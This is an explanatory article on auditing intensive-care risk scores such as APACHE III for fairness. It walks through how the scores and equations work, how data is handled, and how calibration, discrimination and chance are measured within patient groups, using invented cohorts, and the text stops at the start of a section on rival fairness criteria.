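# Fairness audits of clinical risk scores: APACHE III and calibration across patient groups

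## How APACHE III turns a patient's first day in intensive care into a risk of death

An intensive care severity score rates in points how ill a patient is. Staff calculate it from bedside measurements, blood tests, age and medical history. *The APACHE III prognostic system* (Knaus and colleagues, 1991) introduced one of the best-known scores, APACHE III (Acute Physiology, Age, Chronic Health Evaluation). The paper also gave an equation that converts the points, plus a few other facts, into a predicted risk, which is the probability that the patient will die in hospital.

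A fairness audit checks whether those predicted risks are as accurate for one group of patients as for another, for instance Black and white patients, or women and men. Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021) remarked in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* that people had generally assumed the scores were fair across ethnic groups without examining that assumption closely.

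### What the scores are for

Raw death rates are a poor way to compare intensive care units (ICUs) because units admit different patients. A unit that takes the sickest people in a region will lose more of them than one that mostly monitors people after planned surgery, however good its care. The standardised mortality ratio (SMR) helps account for this by dividing observed deaths by predicted deaths. Adding up every patient's predicted risk gives the number of deaths to expect in the group, according to MIT's *apachePatientResult*, a documentation page for eICU, a large database of American ICU records. For example, ten patients with a 20% risk each give two expected deaths. An SMR below 1 means that fewer patients died than the equation predicted, which may or may not reflect good care.

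That reading assumes the predictions were right for the kind of patient the unit treats. Keegan, Gajic and Afessa (2011), in *Severity of illness scoring systems in the intensive care unit*, add that some influences on death rates, such as patients' wishes about life support, have nothing to do with quality. In their example, hospitals, physicians and employers in Cleveland set up a joint programme to compare local ICUs using APACHE III. Two problems compromised the results. Nobody had recalibrated the equation (adjusted its predicted risks to match observed deaths), and the hospitals' discharge practices were changing, which matters a good deal when only deaths in hospital are counted. The practice spread anyway. Philips (2021) says its comparison reports for client ICUs, which use the later version APACHE IVa, date from 2005.

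Researchers similarly use the scores to describe how ill a study's patients were and to adjust for differences between the groups they compare.

Spain (2025), in *Critical Care Scoring Systems*, rates the scores as only moderately accurate for predicting an individual patient's survival and more valuable for monitoring quality and for research. Keegan and colleagues accept that a probability can help a physician talk about prognosis, but they reject using it to decide an individual patient's treatment. Doctors nonetheless came to use APACHE II scores to decide who should receive activated protein C, a drug for severe sepsis, after a reanalysis of the first trial suggested that less sick patients might not benefit. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several professional societies and policy groups also proposed using severity scores to help ration ventilators.

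### From the first day's measurements to points

*Correlation of cardiac troponin T and APACHE III score* lists the three parts of an APACHE III score: acute physiology (up to 252 points), age (up to 24) and chronic illness (up to 23). The maximum is 299, so the state of the patient's body on the first day makes up 84% of the scale.

The physiological part has 17 items:

- heart rate, mean blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate;
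- two measures of how well oxygen gets into the blood, one of them only for patients with a breathing tube, and a measure of acid–base balance;
- haematocrit (the share of the blood that is red cells) and the white cell count;
- creatinine, urea and 24-hour urine output, which reflect the kidneys;
- sodium, glucose, albumin and bilirubin;
- the Glasgow Coma Scale, a rating of consciousness.

Most of these measurements change through the day, and the score uses the worst value from the first 24 hours. MIT's *apacheApsVar*, another page of the eICU documentation, gives a midpoint for most measurements, and the worst value is generally the one furthest from it. The midpoint for heart rate is 75 beats a minute. If a patient's heart rate ranged from 52 to 110, the score uses 110, because it is 35 beats from the midpoint and 52 is only 23 away. This rule can give odd results for temperature, which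 has a midpoint of 38 °C. If a patient's temperature ranged from 36.0 to 39.5 °C, the score uses 36.0 and ignores the fever, because the lower reading is further from the midpoint. The midpoint for albumin is 13.5 g/dL, far above any level found in human blood, so the score always uses the lowest reading. For urea and bilirubin, it uses the highest. Each worst value then receives points, with more points for more abnormal values.

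For the coma scale, a clinician rates the patient's best eye opening (1 to 4), speech (1 to 5) and movement (1 to 6) during a single examination. The totals run from 3 to 15, and the examination with the lowest total goes into the score. In the online calculator of the Australian and New Zealand intensive care society, ANZICS (2018), the speech ratings run from "makes no sounds" to "oriented", so a patient has to hold some sort of conversation with the staff to get full marks.

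Older patients get more points. Only seven chronic conditions add points, all of which weaken the liver or the immune system: liver failure, cirrhosis, lymphoma, leukaemia, cancer that has spread, AIDS and suppressed immunity. Severe chronic heart or lung disease and long-term dialysis add points in APACHE II but not in APACHE III. A patient whose kidneys failed years ago can still get points for high creatinine, because the score does not distinguish old abnormalities from new ones.

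### From points to a predicted risk

Knaus and colleagues offered the score as a way to rank patients within a predefined group, such as people with the same disease, not as a probability. They supplied a separate equation for the risk of death, which combines the score with the patient's disease category and where the patient was treated just before the ICU, such as an emergency department, an operating room or an ordinary ward.

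How much the risk of death rises with a patient's APACHE III score depends on the disease. The 1991 study sorted patients into 78 medical and surgical categories. In every category, five extra points were associated with higher odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving), but the factor by which the odds rose ranged from 1.10 to 1.78. If those factors hold along the scale, 20 extra points multiply the odds by about 1.5 at one extreme and by 10 at the other.

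Knaus's team fitted the equation to data on 17,440 adult admissions to medical and surgical ICUs at 40 US hospitals. Fourteen of the hospitals were large referral centres that volunteered. The team chose the other 26 at random to represent intensive care across the country, which is a better sampling method than most later scores used.

The quality of predicted risks depends on their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the share of patients who die. If a score is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk will die. Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients who die above patients who survive. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

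The first-day APACHE III equation had an AUROC of 0.90. On calibration, Knaus and colleagues reported that 95% of admissions could receive a risk estimate within 3% of the observed death rate. That figure can only describe groups of patients with similar predictions, because a single patient either dies or doesn't. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in death rates between ICUs but only 41% of the variation in outcome between patients. All of these figures pool everyone in the study, so they can be good even when predictions are too high for one group and too low for another.

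### One patient, worked through

Keegan and colleagues note that APACHE III did not spread widely because it was proprietary. Its predecessor, APACHE II, follows the same approach with fewer measurements, and its equation is public. This example applies APACHE II to an invented patient aged 60 with pneumonia and no chronic illness. The points for the measurements come from the table reprinted in *Prevalence of deep vein thrombosis*. The coma scale adds 15 minus the patient's rating.

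| Worst value on the first day | Points |
|---|---|
| Temperature 39.4 °C | 3 |
| Mean blood pressure 62 mmHg | 2 |
| Heart rate 124 a minute | 2 |
| Breathing rate 32 a minute | 1 |
| Arterial oxygen pressure 58 mmHg | 3 |
| Arterial pH 7.30 | 2 |
| White cells 17 thousand per microlitre | 1 |
| Glasgow Coma Scale 12 | 3 |
| Sodium, potassium, creatinine, haematocrit, all normal | 0 |
| Age 60 | 3 |
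| **Total** | **20** |

Medical Algorithms' *Computing the predicted death rate for acutely ill patients with APACHE II* gives the equation in two steps:

logit = −3.517 + 0.146 × score + 0.603 (only after emergency surgery) + diagnosis weight

predicted risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of death. Each extra point adds 0.146 to it, which multiplies the odds by about 1.16. For a patient with 20 points and a respiratory infection, which has a diagnosis weight of 0, the logit is −3.517 + 2.920 = −0.597 and the predicted risk is 35.5%.

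With the same 20 points, a different diagnosis would change the patient's risk. If asthma had been the reason for admission, the weight would be −2.108 and the risk 6%. If a tumour had caused the respiratory failure, the weight would be +0.891 and the risk 57%. Comparing patients on points alone ignores this difference.

In a Turkish study, *Consumption-like Thrombocytopenia Phenotype Predicts ICU Mortality*, Koca, Hunutlu and colleagues (2026) applied the APACHE II equation without any diagnosis weight to 2,188 patients in one medical ICU. The equation predicted that 37.5% would die, and 44.4% did, for an SMR of 1.18. This overall ratio hides large differences between groups. The ratio was 1.06 among patients without cancer and 1.49 among those with active cancer, and patients with fewer than 10 points died at over six times the predicted rate. The study attributes the excess deaths at low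 scores to people with advanced cancer, dementia or a palliative course, whose measurements on arrival looked fairly normal. The study counted only deaths in the ICU, whereas the equation predicts deaths in hospital, so the true shortfall in predicted deaths was probably larger.

### What goes in, and what happens when it is missing

Knaus and colleagues analysed six predictors in 1991: disease, physiology, age, earlier limits on the patient's functioning, other major illnesses and where the patient was treated before the ICU. Race, language and income were not among them, and they are also not inputs to the ANZICS calculator or to the later APACHE equations in MIT's *apachePredVar*.

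The eICU table has a field for sex. In the ANZICS calculator, the "Female" box sits beside the questions about coronary bypass surgery, such as the number of grafts and whether the operation is a repeat, which suggests that the calculator uses sex only for those patients.

An equation that leaves out race can still have errors that differ by race. It gives the same risk to any two patients with the same inputs. If patients in one group die less often than others with identical inputs, for whatever reason, their predicted risks will be too high, and no one can detect this from the calculation alone.

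Missing measurements are a less obvious source of error. The scores treat a missing value as normal and give it no points. Complete sets of first-day results are rare, and albumin and bilirubin are usually the missing values because doctors don't order those tests for everyone. A notebook that demonstrates the eICU tables, notebook.community's *apacheApsVar, apachePredVar, apachePatientResult*, shows the record of one dialysis patient with a high creatinine of 2.81 mg/dL. The fields for urine output, albumin, bilirubin and blood gases all contain −1, the code for missing. Such a patient's unmeasured albumin may have been normal or very low.

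The coma scale poses the same problem, because clinicians cannot rate the consciousness of a sedated patient. *Comparative performance of APACHE II, SOFA, and Charlson Comorbidity Index*, a study of sepsis, used a rating from before the breathing tube was inserted, or 15, the best possible score, if there was none. The study describes this as established practice.

Missing measurements can lower the predicted risk for the pneumonia patient above, even though the patient is just as ill. If the ICU sedated the patient on arrival, before anyone noted a coma rating, the rating of 12 becomes 15, the score falls from 20 to 17, and the predicted risk falls from 35.5% to 26%. If the hospital also has no blood gas results and substitutes no values for them, the score falls another five points and the risk falls to 15%.

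Keegan and colleagues expect missing data to affect APACHE IV most, because it requires so many items. This matters for a fairness audit because data may be missing more often for some groups than for others. If staff test one group of patients less thoroughly than another, that group's scores will understate how sick its patients are.

### The other scores

Much of the modern evidence on fairness concerns scores related to APACHE III, so the table compares them. The sizes and dates for APACHE II and APACHE IV come from *APACHE II* (1985) and *Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) IV* (2006). Keegan and colleagues describe SAPS 3 (the third Simplified Acute Physiology Score), and Sarkar and colleagues describe OASIS (the Oxford Acute Severity of Illness Score) and SOFA (the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment).

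| Score | Where it came from | Main inputs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE II (1985) | 5,815 admissions, 13 hospitals | 12 measurements, age, chronic illness; diagnosis in the equation | Risk of death in hospital |
| APACHE III (1991) | 17,440 admissions, 40 US hospitals | 17 physiological items, age, chronic illness; diagnosis and prior location in the equation | Risk of death in hospital; also length of stay and time on a ventilator |
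| APACHE IV and IVa (IV: 2006) | 110,558 admissions, 45 US hospitals (IV) | The APACHE III score; 116 reasons for admission in the equation | As for APACHE III |
| SAPS 3 (2005) | Patients from five continents | 10 measurements from around the first hour, age, chronic illness, reason for admission | Risk of death in hospital |
| OASIS | 81,087 admissions, 86 US ICUs | 10 items, among them age, time in hospital before the ICU, and planned or emergency admission | Risk of death in hospital |
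| SOFA (1996) | Expert opinion | Six organ systems, 0 to 4 points each | Describing organ failure |
| SOFA-2 (2025) | Expert consensus, then data on over a million patients | The same six systems, with newer drugs, devices and cut-offs | Describing organ failure |

APACHE IV and IVa use the same point scores as the 1991 APACHE III but a different equation to calculate the risk of death. According to notebook.community, there is "no such thing as an APS IV", APS being the acute physiology score. An audit of APACHE IVa therefore also bears on APACHE III if the problem lies in the points, for example in the choice of measurements or the habit of treating missing values as normal. Calibration is a property of the equation, so proof that APACHE IVa overestimates risk for some group does not establish that the 1991 equation did.

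SAPS 3 uses measurements from about the time of admission, before the ICU has had much chance to treat the patient. APACHE's 24-hour window captures more information, but care given on the first day also affects the score. If a unit allows a patient to deteriorate that day, the predicted death rate it is compared against can rise.

Unlike the other scores, SOFA was designed to assess and monitor how badly the organs were working, not to predict death, according to *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis*. It ignores age, diagnosis and chronic illness. It also has no equation to convert a score of 9, for example, into a risk of death, so Sarkar and colleagues could not calculate an SMR for it. People still use it to predict death, and it does so tolerably well. The revised version is only slightly better. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* cites an AUROC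 of 0.79 for SOFA-2 and 0.77 for the original. APACHE IV achieved 0.88 in its own development study.

### The records behind the audits

Most audits use two American databases that are available to outside researchers. The eICU Collaborative Research Database grew out of a telehealth system, in which remote specialists support bedside staff. Sarkar and colleagues report that it contains more than 200,000 patient episodes from 335 ICUs in 208 hospitals, all from 2014 and 2015. It includes APACHE IVa predictions, which is a large part of why APACHE IVa is the version that people audit. MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) contains more than 60,000 ICU admissions between 2001 and 2012, all at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

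MIMIC-III is narrower than eICU but more detailed. According to MIT's documentation, it records each patient's stated ethnicity, primary language and type of insurance, so auditors can compare groups that the scores don't take into account. The accuracy of these labels depends on how they were recorded, however. In both databases, an administrator typically asks the patient or a relative which ethnicity the patient identifies with, or copies the answer from an older record.

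Some patients never enter an audit of APACHE. The system makes no prediction for people who stay in the ICU less than four hours, burns patients, most transplant patients or anyone under 16. Hospitals also differ in how diligently they record the inputs. Among the ten eICU hospitals with the most APACHE records in the notebook.community listing, the share of patients with a record ranged from 59% to 98%.

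## How calibration and discrimination are measured within a group

In a subgroup audit, an auditor with one of these databases divides the patients into groups, for example by recorded ethnicity or primary language, and calculates the same few measures in each. The measures come from general guidance on medical prediction. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, compared 32 performance measures. They recommend the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of whether the predictions lead to better decisions, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the outcome. The *Lancet Digital Health* published the guidance as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part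 2)*, add that calibration measures should ideally come with confidence intervals, both for the whole dataset and for key subgroups such as ethnic groups.

The example throughout is an invented cohort of two groups, A and B, with 1,000 patients each. The groups are equally ill and die at the same rate. The equation predicts the risk of death correctly for group A but overestimates it by a third for group B.

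| Patients in each group | Deaths in each group | Predicted risk, group A | Predicted risk, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 18 (3%) | 3% | 4% |
| 300 | 45 (15%) | 15% | 20% |
| 100 | 45 (45%) | 45% | 60% |
| **1,000** | **108 (10.8%)** | **108 deaths predicted** | **144 deaths predicted** |

### Observed and predicted deaths

The auditor first calculates each group's SMR, which is observed deaths divided by predicted deaths. Outside intensive care, most statisticians call this ratio observed over expected, or O/E. Group A has an SMR of 108/108 = 1.00 and group B has 108/144 = 0.75. The two groups together have an SMR of 216/252 = 0.86, which looks like mild over-prediction for everyone, but predicted deaths equal observed deaths in group A and are a third too high in group B.

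A ratio can make a small error look large. If 1% of a low-risk group die and the equation predicted 2%, the SMR is 0.50, though the error is only one death per hundred patients. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, use the difference instead. They subtract each patient's predicted risk from the outcome, scored as 1 for the event and 0 otherwise, and average the results within the group. For group B this gives (108 − 144)/1,000 = −0.036, which means the equation predicted 3.6 more deaths per hundred patients than occurred. Reporting both the ratio and the difference makes sense.

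Neher and Wolfson also warn that effective treatment can make a score appear to over-predict risk. If doctors use a score to decide who gets a treatment that works, fewer high-risk patients die than predicted, even if the score accurately predicted how many would have died without the treatment. This matters most where a score guides care directly.

### Calibration intercept and slope

An SMR is a single total, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. To check for this, the auditor fits two logistic regressions to the patients in one group. Logistic regression relates the log odds of an event, here death, to other quantities. In this case the only other quantity is the logit of the predicted risk p:

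logit(probability of death) = a + logit(p)

logit(probability of death) = c + b × logit(p)

In the first equation, a is the calibration intercept, which should be 0. A negative value means predicted risks are too high overall, and a positive value means they are too low. Group B has an intercept of −0.42. Since e^(−0.42) ≈ 0.66, the true odds of death in this group are about two-thirds of the predicted odds.

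In the second equation, b is the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme (too high for the sickest patients and too low for the healthiest), and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. Group B's slope is 0.91, slightly below 1, because raising a 45% risk by a third changes the log odds about twice as much as raising a 3% risk by a third.

Software also prints the second equation's intercept, c, which is −0.53 for group B. This is the error at a predicted risk of 50%, where the logit is 0, so it should not be reported as the calibration intercept. Readers also need to check which sign convention a study uses. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes an intercept above 0 as over-estimation, the reverse of the reading given here and in Van Calster and colleagues' guidance.

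Riley and colleagues' worked example shows why the slope is needed. They used data from 38,642 patients to test a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The O/E ratio was nearly perfect at 1.01, but the slope was only 0.72 because the model greatly overestimated the risks of the sickest patients.

### The calibration curve

A calibration curve, unlike the slope, does not require the error to follow a straight line on the logit scale. The auditor plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share of deaths on the vertical axis, and fits a smooth curve to the individual patients' data. Perfectly calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. Group B's curve passes through 3% at a predicted risk of 4%, 15% at 20% and 45% at 60%, so it is below the diagonal throughout, and the gap widens as predicted risk rises.

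Many studies instead sort patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk and plot one point for each group. Riley and colleagues found that this would have hidden the problem in the heart attack model. Most patients had low predicted risks, so nine of the ten points were below 20%, where calibration was fairly good. The tenth point averaged all the patients with higher predicted risks. Their mean prediction was about 40%, and the plot had no points above that.

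The integrated calibration index is the average distance between a calibration curve and the diagonal. For group B it is 0.036. Distance has no sign, so a group whose predicted risks were too low by the same amount would have the same index.

Finazzi, Poole and colleagues (2011) developed a version of the curve for intensive care in *Calibration Belt for Quality-of-Care Assessment Based on Dichotomous Outcomes*. Their method starts from the slope equation, adds squared and higher terms in logit(p) only when they clearly improve the fit, and draws a confidence band around the result. A deviation is probably real wherever the band excludes the diagonal. They applied the method to 2,644 Italian patients scored with SAPS II, the predecessor of SAPS 3. The predictions matched outcomes well at low risks but were too high above about 25%.

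### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

Older papers often report a single p-value from the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. To calculate it, the auditor sorts patients into bands by predicted risk, usually ten, and adds up this quantity over the bands:

(observed deaths − predicted deaths)² / [n × p × (1 − p)]

Here n is the number of patients in the band and p is their average predicted risk. A large total means observed and predicted deaths differ by more than chance would explain. Because the differences are squared, errors in opposite directions can't cancel. In one Italian unit with 194 patients, Finazzi and colleagues found an SMR near 1 (0.96) but a Hosmer–Lemeshow total of 32.4, well above the 10 or so that chance would produce.

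The result depends heavily on the number of patients. Group B's three bands contribute 1.6, 4.7 and 9.4, for a total of 15.6 and a p-value of about 0.001. With a tenth of the patients and the same error, the total would be 1.6 and the p-value 0.67, and a careless reader would conclude that the score was well calibrated. In a very large sample, even a small error can produce a low p-value. If predicted risks were 3% too high in relative terms (15.45% instead of 15%, for instance), a group of 100,000 patients would produce a total of 13.6 and a p-value below 0.005.

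This makes the test especially bad for comparing groups of different sizes. A risk score can fail it in a large majority group because of a trivial error, yet pass in a small minority group despite a serious one. The p-value also doesn't show whether the predictions were too high or too low. Riley and colleagues advise against using the test, as does Van Calster in both papers cited here.

### Four levels of calibration

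In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) arrange these checks in four increasingly strict levels. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* notes that each level implies the ones below it.

| Level | What it requires | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the share of patients who die | SMR, or the calibration intercept |
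| Weak | Also, predicted risks are on average neither too extreme nor too moderate | Intercept and slope together |
| Moderate | Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10% die, and likewise at every other risk | Calibration curve; the Hosmer–Lemeshow test attempts this in bands |
| Strong | Predicted risks are right for every combination of the score's inputs | No complete test; curves for separate groups are a partial one |

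An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 establish only weak calibration, because the curve can still deviate from the diagonal if the errors balance out. Strong calibration is unattainable in practice, since most combinations of APACHE III's inputs occur in one patient or none. The title of Van Calster's 2016 conference abstract, printed in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, describes it as occurring "only in utopia".

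Even a score that is moderately calibrated in the whole population can be miscalibrated within groups. Suppose a score gives a 20% risk to 500 patients in each of two groups, and 15% of these patients die in one group and 25% in the other. Exactly 20% of all 1,000 patients die, so the pooled calibration curve lies on the diagonal at that point. The error appears only when the auditor draws a separate curve for each group. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues therefore place subgroup curves between the moderate and strong levels of calibration.

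### The Brier score

The Brier score measures overall accuracy, which combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (outcome − predicted risk)², where the outcome is 1 for patients who died and 0 for survivors. Lower scores are better. The score is strictly proper, meaning that only the correct probabilities give the lowest score on average.

That property helps when choosing between two models on the same patients, but it doesn't make the Brier score very useful for comparing groups. In the invented cohort, the score is 0.080 for group A and 0.084 for group B. Most of each score comes from the fact that nobody can know in advance which patients with a 15% risk will die, and overestimating the risk by a third adds very little.

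The Brier score also depends on the base rate, which is the share of the group that dies. Giving every patient the group's own base rate as a prediction yields a Brier score of 0.048 if 5% die and 0.16 if 20% die. The healthier group would appear to have far better predictions although nobody had predicted anything about individuals. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by comparing the score with that baseline:

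scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / [base rate × (1 − base rate)]

A value of 0 means the predictions are no better than the baseline, and 1 means they are perfect. The value is 0.16 for group A and 0.13 for group B. The gap is easier to see, but a reader can't tell from these numbers that group B's predicted risks are too high.

### AUROC within a group

To calculate the AUROC for a group, the auditor pairs every patient who died with every patient who survived. Group A has 108 deaths and 892 survivors, which makes 96,336 pairs. In 63,855 of them, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk. In another 24,426 the two risks were the same, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (63,855 + 12,213)/96,336 = 0.79.

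Group B also has an AUROC of 0.79. Its predicted risks are a third too high, but they rank its patients in the same order, so comparing any pair of patients gives the same result. The AUROC for the two groups pooled is also 0.79. An audit that reported only AUROCs would therefore miss the miscalibration in group B.

An error that preserves the order of patients within the group doesn't change the AUROC. For example, multiplying everyone's odds of death by a factor k adds ln k to every logit, which leaves the order the same. Doubling the odds turns risks of 10%, 20% and 50% into 18%, 33% and 67%. If the original risks were right, the calibration intercept moves from 0 to −0.69 and the slope stays at 1. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They pointed out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged,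 but doctors following the model would then advise even the women at highest risk against extensive surgery.

AUROC can also differ between groups when nothing is wrong with the predictions. It depends on case mix, the make-up of a set of patients by age, diagnosis and severity. Ranking is easy in a group that includes both people recovering from planned operations and people in septic shock, and hard in a group whose members are all about equally ill. Consider a group C with the same death rate as group A and equally accurate predictions, but with fewer patients at the extremes:

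| Predicted risk (correct in both groups) | Patients in group A | Patients in group C |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 600 | 400 |
| 15% | 300 | 580 |
| 45% | 100 | 20 |
| **Deaths** | **108** | **108** |
| **SMR** | **1.00** | **1.00** |
| **AUROC** | **0.79** | **0.68** |

Every predicted risk in group C is exactly right, even though the AUROC is only 0.68, compared with 0.79. Dividing patients by age is likely to lower the AUROC in a similar way. Patients within a narrow age band all get about the same number of points for age, so the score can't use age to rank them.

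*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the best possible model will not usually perform equally well in groups whose patients differ, so unequal performance is poor evidence of unfairness by itself. The paper suggests weighting patients so that the groups have the same case mix, and reporting the weighted result alongside the ordinary one. In group C, this means counting each low-risk patient 1.5 times, each middle-risk patient 0.52 times and each high-risk patient 5 times, which raises the AUROC to 0.79 and removes the apparent failure. However, the weighted figure depends heavily on the 20 sickest patients, only nine of whom died. Weighting also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

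Equal death rates do not rule out a case-mix explanation for a gap in discrimination. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) audited models that predict death within a year of a heart transplant. Death rates differed by less than half a percentage point between white, Black and Hispanic recipients, and the study reasonably concluded that base rates could not explain the gap in discrimination. But Groups A and C have identical death rates and different spreads of risk, so an auditor should plot the predicted risks in each group before interpreting a gap in AUROC.

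### How much could be chance

Everything so far has treated the observed deaths as if they revealed the true risks. In a real group they are partly luck. A rough 95% confidence interval for an SMR needs only the number of deaths:

SMR × e^(±1.96 / √deaths)

With 108 deaths, group B's SMR of 0.75 has an interval from 0.62 to 0.91. This excludes 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In a group a tenth the size, with 11 deaths against 14.4 predicted, the SMR would be almost the same and the interval would run from 0.42 to 1.38. It takes about 47 deaths for an SMR of 0.75 to be distinguishable from 1. (The formula makes the interval slightly too wide when deaths are common.)

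Small groups often have far fewer deaths than that. Sarkar and colleagues left Native American patients out of their analysis because there were only 946 in eICU and 57 in MIMIC-III. At a death rate of 10%, 57 patients would include about six deaths, and an SMR of 1.00 would have an interval from 0.45 to 2.2. The heart transplant study reported results for its "Other" category, which had 54 deaths, but said that the category "supports no finding of its own". *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on the reliability of audits, notes that a clean result looks the same whether no disparity exists or the subgroup was too small to show one.

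Calibration curves need the most data. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Where the model predicted a risk below 5%, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies.

A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 events and 100 non-events to estimate the AUROC or calibration slope, and at least 200 of each to plot a calibration curve. In an audit, each group must meet these minimums separately. If 10% of a group's patients die, the group needs 2,000 patients for a calibration curve.

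Riley and Snell's team prefer to calculate the required sample size for each model. For the COVID-19 model, a reasonably precise AUROC required 347 patients, but a reasonably precise calibration slope required 949, including 408 with the event. A group can therefore be large enough to estimate the AUROC but much too small to estimate the slope. The slope requires even more patients when their risks are similar, so small minority groups with a narrow range of severity are among the hardest to audit.

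*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) presents a method for getting usable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. The method fits one regression across all groups, so the estimates for small groups also use data from the others. This helps only to the extent that a small group resembles the rest in the ways the regression assumes, and the auditor may be trying to find out whether it does.

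### Comparing one group with another

An audit usually compares groups, and the difference between them needs its own interval, because two groups can differ even when their separate intervals overlap. Group A's SMR has an interval from 0.83 to 1.21, which overlaps with group B's interval of 0.62 to 0.91, but the ratio of the two SMRs is 0.75 with an interval from 0.57 to 0.98, which excludes 1. In eICU, Sarkar and colleagues could not clearly separate the Black and Hispanic groups from the Asian and white groups by inspecting the intervals, but a direct test found a difference between the Black and white SMRs.

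For measures without a simple formula, auditors use the bootstrap. The auditor draws patients at random from each group, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original, so some patients appear more than once. The auditor then recalculates the measure in each group and records the difference. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences form the confidence interval. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used this method for differences in AUROC. The malnutrition study used only 100 repetitions, which leaves two or three results beyond each end of the interval and makes the ends unreliable.

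The heart transplant study used likelihood-ratio tests to compare intercepts and slopes between groups. The intercept test fits the intercept equation to all patients twice, first with a single intercept and then with a separate one for each group, and checks whether the second version fits better than chance would explain. The slope test allows separate intercepts in both versions but separate slopes only in the second, so that a general tendency to over-predict for one group isn't mistaken for a difference in slope. Some differences will appear by chance when there are several groups and measures, so the malnutrition study applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

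All these methods assume that patients' outcomes are independent. Patients in the same hospital share its staff, equipment and discharge habits, so their outcomes tend to be alike, and ordinary intervals are too narrow. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of patients per hospital and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same hospital. With 50 patients from each hospital and a correlation of just 0.02, the variance nearly doubles, and the interval for group B's SMR widens from 0.62–0.91 to 0.58–0.98. An auditor using a bootstrap can account for this correlation by resampling whole hospitals instead of single patients.

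Differences between hospitals can also distort a group's estimate. If most of group B's patients were treated at a few hospitals with unusually low death rates, the group would have a low SMR even if the equation were equally accurate for all groups within each hospital. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, from the same series as Riley's papers, describes measuring performance separately in each hospital or region and then combining the results with a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows true performance to vary between them. Comparing groups within each hospital in this way removes much of the distortion, but few hospitals have enough deaths in a small group for a reliable comparison. MIMIC-III avoids the problem because it covers only one hospital, but its results describe only that hospital.

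### Scores that give points but no risk

SOFA does not give a predicted risk, so an auditor can calculate its AUROC within a group but not its SMR, calibration intercept or calibration slope. Auditors can work around this in two ways.

Sarkar and colleagues sorted patients into three bands of SOFA points (0–7, 8–11 and above 11) taken from proposed rules for allocating ventilators. Within each band, they compared each ethnic group's death rate with the rate for all patients. This method requires no equation and is easy to understand, but the bands are wide. If one group's patients mostly have 1 or 2 points and another's mostly have 6 or 7, they fall in the same band, and the first group will have a lower death rate even if patients with the same score have the same risk of death in both groups.

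Ellen and colleagues instead converted points to risks by fitting a logistic regression to their whole cohort, with death in the ICU as the outcome and the SOFA-2 score as the only input. They then used the predicted risks to calculate a calibration intercept and slope for each group. As they acknowledge, the overall intercept must be close to 0 and the overall slope close to 1, because they fitted the regression to the same patients. Good overall calibration is therefore not evidence in the score's favour, and only departures from these values within groups are informative.

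Even those departures depend on which patients the equation was fitted to. Suppose that two groups of equal size have the same points, and that 12% of one and 8% of the other die. A regression fitted to both groups gives everyone a risk of 10%. The SMRs are then 1.2 and 0.8, as if the score under-predicted for the first group and over-predicted for the second. An equation fitted to an earlier set of patients might give everyone a risk of 16%. The SMRs would then be 0.75 and 0.50, which means over-prediction for both. The first group's SMR is 1.5 times the second's in both cases, and the fitted risks can establish only that ratio.

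The SMRs also depend on the relative sizes of the groups. If the group with the 12% death rate made up nine-tenths of the cohort, the fitted risk would be 11.6%. The majority's SMR would be 1.03 and the minority's 0.69, even though the death rates had not changed. Sarkar and colleagues' comparison with all patients has the same drawback, since a large group is compared mostly with itself. To find out whether risks are too high in absolute terms, an auditor has to use an equation fitted to other patients, and any error could then come from that equation as well as from the points.

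## Why a calibrated score can fail other tests of fairness

If a score is well calibrated in every group, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the predicted outcome, whichever group they belong to. But hospitals often act on a cutoff instead of the risk itself. A score above the cutoff may trigger an alarm, bring a specialist to the bedside or, under some rationing plans from the COVID-19 pandemic, lower a patient's priority for a ventilator. Any cutoff will misclassify some patients, and these errors can fall mostly on one group even when the score is calibrated in all of them.

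### The rival criteria

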